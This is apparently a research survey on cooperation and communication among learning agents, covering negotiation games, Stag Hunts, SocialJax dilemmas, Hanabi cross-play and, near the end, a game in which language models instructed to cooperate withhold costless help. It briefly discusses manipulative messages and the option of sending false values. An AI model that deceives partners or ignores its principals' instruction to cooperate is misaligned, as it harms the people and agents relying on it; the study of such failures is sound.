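An experiment that crosses a message channel with a shared reward can show whether messages help only agents that share a reward. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ran one in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, using reinforcement-learning agents. These were small neural networks that started without a language and had to learn any meaning their symbols had. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since language models already know a language, but few experiments have crossed messages and rewards so cleanly.

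### The negotiation game

Two agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent has its own private value, from 0 to 10, for one unit of each item. The agents take turns either proposing which items to keep or accepting the other's latest proposal. When an agent accepts, the game ends, the proposer gets what it asked for and the other agent gets the rest. If they run out of turns, or if an agent accepts a proposal that asks for more than the pool contains, both get nothing. Cao and colleagues drew the turn limit at random between 4 and 10. With a known limit, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

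In one recorded game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The second agent first asked for four peppers and two cherries, then for four peppers and one cherry. That last split is worth 35 to the second agent and 37 to the first, or 72 in total. The best possible total is 77, which requires each item to go to an agent that values it most. Cao and colleagues score a game by dividing the actual total by the best one, which gives 0.94 here.

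The agents had two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent what the other had proposed, and a proposal bound the agent that made it. The symbol channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. These messages were cheap talk, meaning they didn't bind the sender. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made binding proposals, but their partners had to accept or reject them without seeing them.

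Each selfish agent received the value of its own items, while prosocial agents had a shared reward: both received the sum of the two agents' values. Cao and colleagues trained new pairs for every combination of channel and reward, with 20 runs of each.

### Scores for each channel and reward

The table gives the range of scores for the middle half of games.

| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
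|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| **Symbols** | 0.61–0.94 | 1.00–1.00 |
| **Proposals** | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| **Both** | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |

Selfish agents averaged 0.77 without a channel and 0.75 with symbols, so sending symbols did not help them. Prosocial agents averaged 0.95 without a channel and 0.99 with symbols. The experiment is known for this interaction between channel and reward, but the interaction is small compared with the effect of the prosocial reward, which raised the average from 0.77 to 0.95 without a channel.

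The scale makes the selfish agents look more successful than they were. If values are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. An agent that takes the whole pool therefore captures about 73% of the best total. Selfish agents with symbols did roughly this. Cao and colleagues report that one agent or the other, at random, took all the items, and that the agents' messages were mostly one repeated symbol.

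A similar calculation explains how prosocial agents did so well without exchanging symbols. An agent can keep the items it values above 5 and leave the rest to its partner, without knowing what the partner wants. This rule achieves about 93% of the best total. Symbols could add only the remaining 7% or so, which the agents lost by not knowing each other's values.

To find out what the symbols conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the agents' private values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, the classifiers predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time but the first agent's only 26% of the time. Uninformed guesses would be correct 20% of the time. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first had learned to use them to work out a good division. For selfish pairs, the corresponding figures were 25% and 21%.

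### Whether language needs cooperation

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but their selfish agents had little reason to talk. With only the symbol channel open, an agent can't see the proposal it is accepting, so its decision can't depend on the terms. A selfish proposer therefore does best to ask for everything, whatever it has said, and the agents learned to do so. A promise to be generous would be worthless, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The failure persisted because of a conflict of interest that the hidden proposals made worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that repeated games might make messages more trustworthy by letting agents punish partners whose proposals did not match their words.

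With both channels open, selfish agents had more to talk about because they could see the terms before accepting them. They averaged 0.87, and symbols brought no clear improvement over proposals alone. Prosocial agents did not benefit from adding symbols to proposals either, despite their shared reward. They averaged 0.92 with both channels, 0.93 with proposals alone and 0.99 with symbols alone, so adding proposals to symbols left them worse off. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the learning process, in which the agents may have settled on using proposals and never discovered the better method. The same difficulty could have kept selfish agents from using symbols, whatever their interests.

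The results also depend on how the game ends. Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed limit of ten turns and obtained these average scores.

| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| **Symbols** | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| **Proposals** | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **Both** | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Here symbols more than tripled the selfish agents' score, to 0.74. That is again about what a pair scores when one agent takes everything, so the symbols may only have helped the agents avoid ending with nothing. An experimenter who had run only this version might have concluded that cheap talk had repaired a coordination failure among self-interested agents. The symbols may have served as a clock. Each agent saw only the pool, its own values and its partner's latest message and proposal, so without a channel it could not tell how many turns had passed.

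A comparison between purely selfish agents and agents with a fully shared reward also leaves out everything in between, where theory predicts some communication. Suppose that a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a listener has to choose a number. The listener wants to match the speaker's number, while the speaker wants the listener to choose a number higher by *b*. The speaker can say "low" when its number is below some cutoff *x* and "high" when it is above. The listener then chooses the middle of the range it has heard, either *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. For both messages to be credible, a speaker whose number is exactly *x* must be indifferent between them, so its preferred choice has to lie halfway between the listener's two replies:

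*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, that is, *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two words still convey useful information. If *b* is 1/4 or more, no positive cutoff exists and only babbling remains. This is a simple case of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, which Cao and colleagues cite in support of their finding.

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) modified a game with one sender and one receiver so that they could vary the degree of conflict between them. Standard learning algorithms produced communication between partly competing agents, and the agents communicated more when they had more interests in common. The researchers also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which a message influences the listener in a way that benefits the speaker and harms the listener. Because a listener can respond to a message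 that harms it, an experimenter should also check whether each agent earned more before concluding that a channel helped both.

Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. After they slightly modified the game, competing agents learned to communicate. Their results suggest that agents need some common interest, but not a shared reward, to develop a language. This is a weaker claim than the one Cao and colleagues made.

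Later work has moved to language models. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game on which Cao and colleagues based theirs. They trained models by having them play against themselves, with objectives ranging from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Training multiplied scores by 14 to 17 in self-play and by 2.5 to 6 with human partners, in both cooperation and competition. These figures measure the benefit of training with a given objective, so they don't show how much the models gained from being able to talk.

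### Learners that never find the channel

Lazaridou and Baroni's survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that cheap talk poses no incentive problem in cooperative games, where communication can only raise the agents' payoffs. But the agents still have to learn how to communicate.

Two learners can get stuck babbling even when they share a reward, because neither gains by changing alone. Both have to change in compatible ways to escape, while each is learning from a partner whose behaviour keeps shifting. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can treat other agents as part of a fixed environment only while those agents are not learning.

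Learners may also fail to discover that they have a channel. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put two agents in separate rooms of a maze. The receiver has to leave by one of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. A hint from the sender gets through only if both agents are standing in working phone booths. Both agents get 1 point if the receiver chooses the right exit and lose half a point if it chooses the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 points on average.

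Agents ended up guessing under all five established learning methods tested, including two that use information about the whole maze during training to work out which actions deserve credit. The senders never learned to go to the booth, because going there earns nothing until the sender has learned to give useful hints and the receiver has learned to follow them.

Lo and colleagues solved the problem in two parts. First, they gave the agents a bonus for reaching places where the sender's actions could change what the receiver observed. Once the agents had found the booths, a second method taught them a code by passing information about the receiver's errors back to the sender. The agents then scored well above 0.25, but went back to guessing without either part of the method.

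Recording how often the agents visited the booths would have been enough to show the real problem. Without that record, an experimenter who saw only the five failed methods might have concluded that the channel was useless or that the agents would not cooperate.

### Signals without listeners

Even informative messages may have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message can change its behaviour. Cao and colleagues measured positive signalling when they trained classifiers to predict private values from the messages.

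Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents on small matrix games with a cheap-talk channel. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they averaged 1.001 points, where mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3. In Battle of the Sexes, where the agents choose between an opera and a prize fight, they averaged 1.5, the highest average possible. They had adapted to each other over many rounds and settled on one of the two events, so there was no coordination failure for messages to repair.

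To make partners harder to predict, the researchers then drew new payoffs at random in every round and showed them to both agents. The messages now revealed what the speaker was about to do. The listeners hardly ever used this information, even though anyone reading the messages would have concluded that the agents were telling each other their plans.

The evidence came from changing the message while keeping everything else in the situation the same. For each possible message *m*, the experimenter calculates the probability *p*(*a* | *m*) that the listener will take each action *a*. If *p*(*m*) is the probability that the speaker sends *m*, and *p*(*a*) is the listener's overall probability of taking *a*, the message's influence is

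Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) log [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all messages and actions. Imagine a hunter who hunts stag 90% of the time after hearing "stag" and 10% of the time after hearing "hare". If the two messages are equally common, the influence is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the hunter's choice doesn't depend on the word, it is 0.

In games with two actions per player, the average influence of messages was only 0.022 above the level at which they make no difference. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of these games, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions per player.

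As a second check, the researchers trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it reached the listener. These agents could not communicate, yet the messages they sent predicted their actions just as well as before, and they earned the same rewards. The messages still predicted actions because the same layers of the network produced both, so information about the action leaked into the message. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, the relationship almost disappeared. The listeners had little use for the messages anyway, because they could already learn about as much from the payoffs about what their partners would do.

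This test needs to change the message within a single situation, because averaging across situations can hide the message's effect. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully and a listener always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random between games, the best reply to "I will take the first action" will be the first action in some games and the second in others. Averaged over many games, the message would seem unrelated to the listener's choice, even though the listener used it every time.

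Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test. A neural network may perform badly because it has never seen an empty message, even if the messages it used to receive meant nothing. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. For language models, the replays by Lorè and colleagues come close to the test that alters messages. They showed that a model may also respond to an irrelevant sentence, so a response alone does not prove that the listener has understood.

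### Successful misunderstandings

Two agents can signal, listen and earn the highest possible reward while using the same signals in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues showed this in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) with agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action. Both agents get 1 point if the receiver chooses it and lose 1 point otherwise, but neither knows the rule and the sender never sees what the receiver did.

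Suppose the correct action is to open the switch for red and close it for green. The first agent says "ba" when it sees red, and the second has learned to open the switch on hearing "ba". When they swap roles, the second agent says "ba" when it sees green, and the first has learned to close the switch on hearing it. The agents never make a mistake, even though "ba" means red when one of them says it and green when the other does.

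The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, and by the end of the first phase the pairs were earning full reward. In about 40% of runs, the two agents used the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they consistently used them in opposite ways. When a third agent joined, the average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.62, and it had recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Only the pairs that had agreed on meanings managed to adapt to the newcomer.

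Groups of three agents that all played with one another from the start avoided the problem almost entirely. If one agent uses "ba" to mean red and another uses it to mean green, a third agent that hears it from both can't satisfy both. These groups averaged 0.99, and returned to that level after a fourth agent joined. But if two of the three never played together at first, the average dropped to about 0.7 once they did.

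Cao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one agent with a community of ten partners. They found only one community in which prosocial agents used the symbols to exchange information, and even there, different partners used them in largely unrelated ways. An experimenter who tests only the original pair could therefore record a complete recovery that disappears with a new partner. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest including a third agent during learning and removing it afterwards, to make sure that the other two learn the same meanings.

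## Paying learning agents from a common reward

The prosocial negotiators did much better than the selfish ones, but this does not show why the selfish pairs failed, because a shared reward can help in different ways. It removes the conflict of interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only makes cooperating less risky in the Stag Hunt.

### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely the more reward they earn. Each agent could hunt stag or forage for mushrooms. Two hunters got 2 points each, and a forager always got 1. A lone hunter got *g* points, and the paper varied *g* to change the risk of hunting. A prosocial agent gave weight α to its partner's reward and 1 − α to its own. The experiments compared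 selfish agents (α = 0) with agents that weighted both rewards equally (α = 1/2).

With these payoffs, hunting is at least as good as foraging if the agent thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least

(1 − α)(1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*).

If a lone hunter loses 4 points, a selfish agent has to be 5/6 sure that its partner will hunt, while a prosocial agent has to be only 5/12 sure. As the loss grows, the selfish agent's threshold approaches certainty, but the prosocial agent's stays below one half.

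As in Aumann's Stag Hunt, sharing rewards changes the payoffs only when one agent hunts and the other forages. A pair that has settled into an equilibrium rarely mismatches in this way, but a pair that is still learning often does, and the rewards it gets from mismatching affect which equilibrium it reaches.

Selfish pairs did poorly in the experiment. Making both agents prosocial helped, and making only one prosocial helped almost as much but did not guarantee success. In the example above, the selfish partner's threshold stays at 5/6, but as the prosocial agent hunts more often, the partner learns that hunting earns it more reward and starts hunting too.

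Changing one agent's reward is also a better diagnostic test than changing both. The partner still receives only its own reward, so if it learns to cooperate, cooperation must have been in its interest once the other agent cooperated. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner would learn to exploit the prosocial agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer warn. The test works only if agents cannot base their choices on earlier rounds, as was the case here.

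One agent has less influence in a larger group. In a star-shaped network of five agents, where a central agent played with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. One prosocial agent made little difference when every agent played with every other.

In another game, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5. Effort reduced the agent's own reward, and everyone's return depended on the lowest effort in the group. This happened even when that return was high. An agent that works harder than the others lowers its own reward without helping anyone, so caring about the others gives it no reason to raise its effort first.

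Agents also have to come across the cooperative outcome while exploring. In a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid, both agents had to step on a moving stag at the same moment to catch it. When the stag ran away from them, they never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to reach it together by chance.

### Dirty rivers and disappearing apples

Cooperation is a single action in a matrix game, but in many environments that researchers use to study social dilemmas, it is a long sequence of actions whose benefits come later. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built nine such environments and trained agents in each with different rewards. In Clean Up, agents earn reward by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked all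 its apples.

The table shows average returns for seven of the environments. The ratio is the weight an agent puts on another agent's reward relative to its own, so 0 means individual reward and 1 means common reward.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| **Commons Harvest, open** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
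| **Coop Mining** | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| **Mushrooms** | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma arena** | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Common reward beat individual reward in all nine environments. The improvement was most striking in Clean Up, where agents on individual reward earned nothing. Selfishness alone does not seem to explain that failure. Each agent would rather pick apples while another cleans, but if nobody cleans, there are no apples to pick, so even selfish agents would gain if a few of them cleaned.

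Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents clean if they have already learned how. They first trained a single agent in the environment, then gradually added others. In one recording, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples once these appeared, and went back to cleaning only when the apples ran out. An agent without this preparation may have to clean for many steps before it gets any reward. The zero for Clean Up therefore probably reflects a failure to discover cleaning as well as a conflict of interest.

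### Schelling diagrams

Researchers use a Schelling diagram to test whether an environment contains a conflict of interest. They choose one cooperative policy and one defecting policy and let groups play with every mix of the two. The diagram plots the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other agents that cooperate.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an agent to defect. They call it greed when a defector earns more than a cooperator while all the others cooperate, and fear when a defector earns more while few or none of the others cooperate. Greed is a conflict of interest because it gives an agent a reason to abandon the cooperative outcome. If an environment has fear but no greed, agents that all defect have suffered a coordination failure, because each would do better by cooperating if the rest did. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both fear and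 greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

Guo and colleagues count an environment as a social dilemma if it has either greed or fear and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so their label covers both conflicts of interest and coordination failures. They trained cooperators on common reward and defectors on individual reward, and found mainly greed in Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. In the other six environments, including all three versions of Commons Harvest, they found fear, and an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. Common reward raised returns in both groups of environments, so higher returns alone do not show which kind of failure the agents had.

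Willis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Commons Harvest. In their diagram for seven agents, a defector earned more than a cooperator however many of the others cooperated. The two studies used different maps and policies. Guo and colleagues' cooperators had learned from a common reward, while Willis and colleagues' cooperators had kept more weight on their own reward.

The disagreement reveals a limit of Schelling diagrams, which compare only two policies. If an agent among cooperators earns more by defecting than by cooperating, the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. If it earns less by defecting, some other policy might still earn more than cooperating. For example, an agent could take as many apples as possible while leaving one in every patch so that the patch survives. Finding greed is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find it.

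### Measuring how much sharing agents need

Reward mixing can also serve as a graded test by measuring the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. This level is easy to calculate for a matrix game. For longer games, Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents on individual reward until they behaved selfishly, then increasing reward sharing in steps and continuing the training at each step. They looked for the largest share of its own reward each agent could keep with the group still doing about as well as it did at the best sharing level tested.

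The experiments started from selfish agents by design, because if agents leave a selfish equilibrium once they share enough, that suggests no such equilibrium remains at that level of sharing. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well on individual reward, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches, because each agent bore less of the harm from its own overharvesting. With seven agents, the total reward averaged 295 when each kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. At 29%, an agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's.

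In Clean Up, the estimate was between 25% and 29%. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 25% of its reward gets twice as much reward from an apple it picks as from one that another agent picks. This corresponds to a ratio of 0.5, which was the best ratio for Clean Up in SocialJax. Once the agents shared enough, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

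A low self-interest level does not always mean a strong conflict of interest. In one Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each, two foragers get 1 each, and a lone hunter gets 0 while the forager gets 3. An agent whose partner hunts should always hunt too, since 4 exceeds 3, so there is no conflict. If the partner forages, an agent that gives its own reward weight *w* and its partner's 1 − *w* gets 3(1 − *w*) by hunting and 1 by foraging. Hunting is better only if *w* is below 2/3, which is also the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. The two games have the same self-interest level, but in the Stag Hunt it measures only the risk that the partner forages.

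The same confusion could arise in Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Returns fell sharply when the reward was less than fully common, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is particularly strong. But their Schelling diagram shows fear, so agents may have needed a fully common reward because giving is risky unless the others give too.

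How much reward agents need to share also depends on where training starts. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that knew the environment but had never met other agents. These agents learned to cooperate even when they shared slightly less than the estimate called for, though they learned more slowly. At that level of sharing, agents that start out selfish can stay selfish even though agents without that history learn to cooperate. Their failure to cooperate therefore looks more like a coordination failure than a conflict of interest.

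In one environment, sharing rewards did not help. Externality Mushrooms has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five, or 0.4 each. An agent gets less at first from eating a green mushroom, but this makes more of them grow, and the agent gets a share whenever the others eat those. Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents were generally better off eating green mushrooms too. Agents trained in the full group from the start did not learn this because the benefits came much later. Agents that had begun in smaller groups did learn it, because each share of a green mushroom is larger when there are fewer agents.

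The agents that ate red mushrooms therefore had a competence failure caused by the way they learned, not a dilemma. In SocialJax's version of the game, a ratio of 0.5 raised the return from 232 to 415. Part of that improvement may have come from making the benefits easier to notice, because a fully shared reward immediately credits an agent with all the points a mushroom brings the group.

### The climbing game

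Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all receive the same reward. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier used the climbing game to show how. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives the payoffs below. One agent chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
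| **A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The highest reward is 11, which the agents get when the row agent chooses C and the column agent chooses A. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, but learners seldom find it. If both begin by choosing at random, the row agent averages 3.7 points from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to choose A. The column agent averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 from the same three choices, so it learns to choose C, and they end up with a reward of 5.

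From there, the column agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and the row agent can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. Now they are stuck, because reaching 11 would require both to change at once, and if only one does, both lose 30 points. If the column agent might choose either A or B, the row agent needs to be about 77% sure that it will choose A before A becomes the row agent's best choice.

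A shared reward cannot repair this coordination failure, because the agents already share one. Two rational agents could solve it by talking, since neither would have any reason to lie. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined another remedy, letting the part of the training system that estimates the value of actions see what both agents do. In the climbing game, this does not change the expected learning signal. Each agent still has to choose without knowing the other's action, so C still looks bad on average. The game remains a standard test for new methods, and *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms still settle on the safer outcomes.

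A related game adds a choice between two equally good outcomes. Two combinations of actions earn 10 points, a safe combination earns 2, and both agents are penalized if they mix actions from the two best combinations. An agent whose partner chooses at random does better with the safe action whenever the penalty is more than 8 points. The 2020 benchmark used penalties of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so in every version except the one with no penalty, the agents begin with a reason to avoid both of the best outcomes.

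### Who earned the reward?

The "lazy" agents that a team reward can produce are one result of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which actions earned a reward. If the individual rewards of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount from one episode to the next, their total has seven times the variance of a single agent's reward. An agent that saw only the total would need about seven times as many episodes to measure how an action affects its own apple-picking. Individual reward avoids this noise but leaves out the action's effect on everyone else, so a mixture can work better than either.

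This is probably why agents in Clean Up earned 1,780 when they put half as much weight on each other's rewards as on their own, but only 970 when they shared all rewards. The difference is larger than the variation between training runs, although the half-weight runs had a standard deviation of 340. An experimenter who compared only individual and common reward would have missed the best result.

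The result was more extreme in Commons Harvest, where seven agents on a fully shared reward earned less in total than one agent alone in the environment. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stayed in a corner. The agents had no conflict of interest and had the skills this solution required, but they had learned separately and did not find it.

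### Good scores with the wrong partner

Agents that score almost perfectly on a shared reward may still have learned to cooperate only with each other. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Experienced players agree on conventions that let a hint mean more than its literal content.

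Agents that train together can invent such conventions too, but agents trained separately won't necessarily invent the same ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The 12 agents trained with each method differed in network design, random seed, or both.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
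|---|---|---|
| **Standard method** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Standard method with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Standard method with extra prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Extra prediction task and Other-Play** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents using the standard method could play Hanabi, and the agents in each pair shared a goal. They failed because they used signals differently. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play the second card.

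Other-Play prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices of this kind. In a simple example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine. Two agents that have not trained together and pick among those nine at random will match only one time in nine. They do better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

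To teach agents to make that choice, Other-Play randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, such as the levers or the colours in Hanabi. If π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies and φ is a random relabelling, training maximises

E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

where *J* is the expected reward and the average runs over all possible relabellings. A convention that depends on a particular colour earns little under this objective, because the partner may see that colour as a different one.

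Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a standard one. The standard agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so its good results with near copies did not extend to people.

Other-Play does not fully solve the problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with agents from two other runs. The underlying learning algorithm also matters. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that making agents act more randomly during training, then having them always choose their most probable action, can greatly change how well they play with agents they did not train with.

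Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether Other-Play agents still cooperate when different developers build them. They trained agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, using 22 versions of the same method that differed in technical details. They then discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored poorly even with their own training partners, so that incompetence would not be mistaken for a coordination failure. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one game and one training method, and all the agents' developers had in effect agreed to use Other-Play.

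Language models may have less trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play Hanabi, including the 2025 models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini. The best averaged about 15 points, well below agents trained specifically for the game. But when different models played together, their score was between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. One possible reason is that the models learned their conventions from the same human writing instead of each inventing its own.

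### Retraining an agent or telling it about a new reward

In the reinforcement-learning experiments with mixed rewards, the agents learned from the changed reward. Training new agents from scratch, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did, shows which outcome the learning method tends to reach under that reward. Continuing to train selfish agents, as Willis and colleagues did, shows whether they can leave the outcome they were stuck in. Neither result shows how the original agents would have responded to a change in reward alone. A trained network of this kind chooses actions from what it observes, so changing its reward has no effect until training resumes.

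After agents have learned to cooperate on a shared reward, the experimenter can restore their individual rewards and continue training. The agents should keep hunting stag in a Stag Hunt, because neither gains by stopping alone, but go back to defecting in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. This check would distinguish the two kinds of failure even though the shared reward led to cooperation in both games.

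With a language model, the experimenter can keep the agent fixed and describe the new payoffs in the prompt, but the reward is then only a description, which the model may misunderstand or ignore. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, models that could not exchange messages still contributed nothing when a higher multiplier meant they would lose no points by contributing. They may have expected no benefit from contributing, overlooked that they would lose nothing, or pursued something other than the total number of points.

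## Language models that withhold free help

An experimenter can also give language models a common goal by stating it in the prompt. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a game in which an agent loses nothing by helping another. Six of the eight models achieved at most about half of what the group could have achieved.

### How the game works

Ten copies of one model act as employees of the same company for twenty rounds. They start with 100 different pieces of information between them, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces picked at random from the 100, so an agent usually has to get most of them from others. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit. Each submitted task earns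 the agent $10,000 and is replaced by a new one.

An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task but costs the sender nothing. The prompt tells all ten agents to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling. Each task takes two rounds, one to request and receive the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 200 in twenty rounds. The program did slightly better because pieces spread during the game, so agents sometimes already held what a new task required.

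### Why the sender is indifferent

A version with two agents shows the incentives. Each agent holds a piece that is worth 1 point to the other.

| | Send | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Send** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Withhold** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent's choice affects its own payoff, so all four cells are Nash equilibria. There is no conflict of interest, because an agent gains nothing by withholding from a partner who sends. Unlike hunting stag, sending carries no risk, because an agent whose partner withholds gets 0 whether it sends or not.

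If the agent gives any weight to the other's reward, sending is strictly better whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperation becomes dominant only when an agent puts more than a third of the weight on the other's reward. An agent that follows the instruction to maximise total revenue weights both rewards equally, so it should always send. Yadav and colleagues use the term "instruction-utility gap" for the difference between this instructed objective and the agent's own payoff, which gives it no reason to send or withhold.

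Mutual withholding still meets the definition of a coordination failure, because mutual sending is a better equilibrium. But agents that follow the instruction can avoid it without messages, signals or confidence in each other.

Playing for twenty rounds complicates this slightly, because an agent might raise its own revenue by holding back a piece until it gets one in return, if the others also share only in exchange for something. Bargaining gains nothing against agents that send whatever anyone requests. A group of bargainers could therefore delay one another, even though each would do at least as well if all of them shared freely.

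### Results without any help

Yadav and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models, all from 2025. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, completing 78.9% as many tasks as the program, and GPT-4.1-mini did worst, at 5.8%. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9%, while the company's less capable o3-mini reached 50.4%.

Across the eight models, performance had almost no correlation with general capability (r = 0.16), as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. With only eight models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that more capable models don't always cooperate better.

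The overall pattern mostly held when the game ran for longer or with more agents. o3 reached about 25% of the ceiling with thirty rounds and 18% with twenty agents, while Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 73% with twenty agents. Yadav and colleagues report that larger groups were much less efficient at submitting tasks once they had the necessary pieces. But they calculated efficiency differently for the two group sizes. Their figures for twenty agents equal the number of tasks completed divided by 400, which is not the measure they used for ten agents, so the apparent drop comes at least partly from the change of measure. DeepSeek-R1 did get much worse in the larger group, completing about 82 tasks while the program completed 400.

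### Automating one side of the exchange

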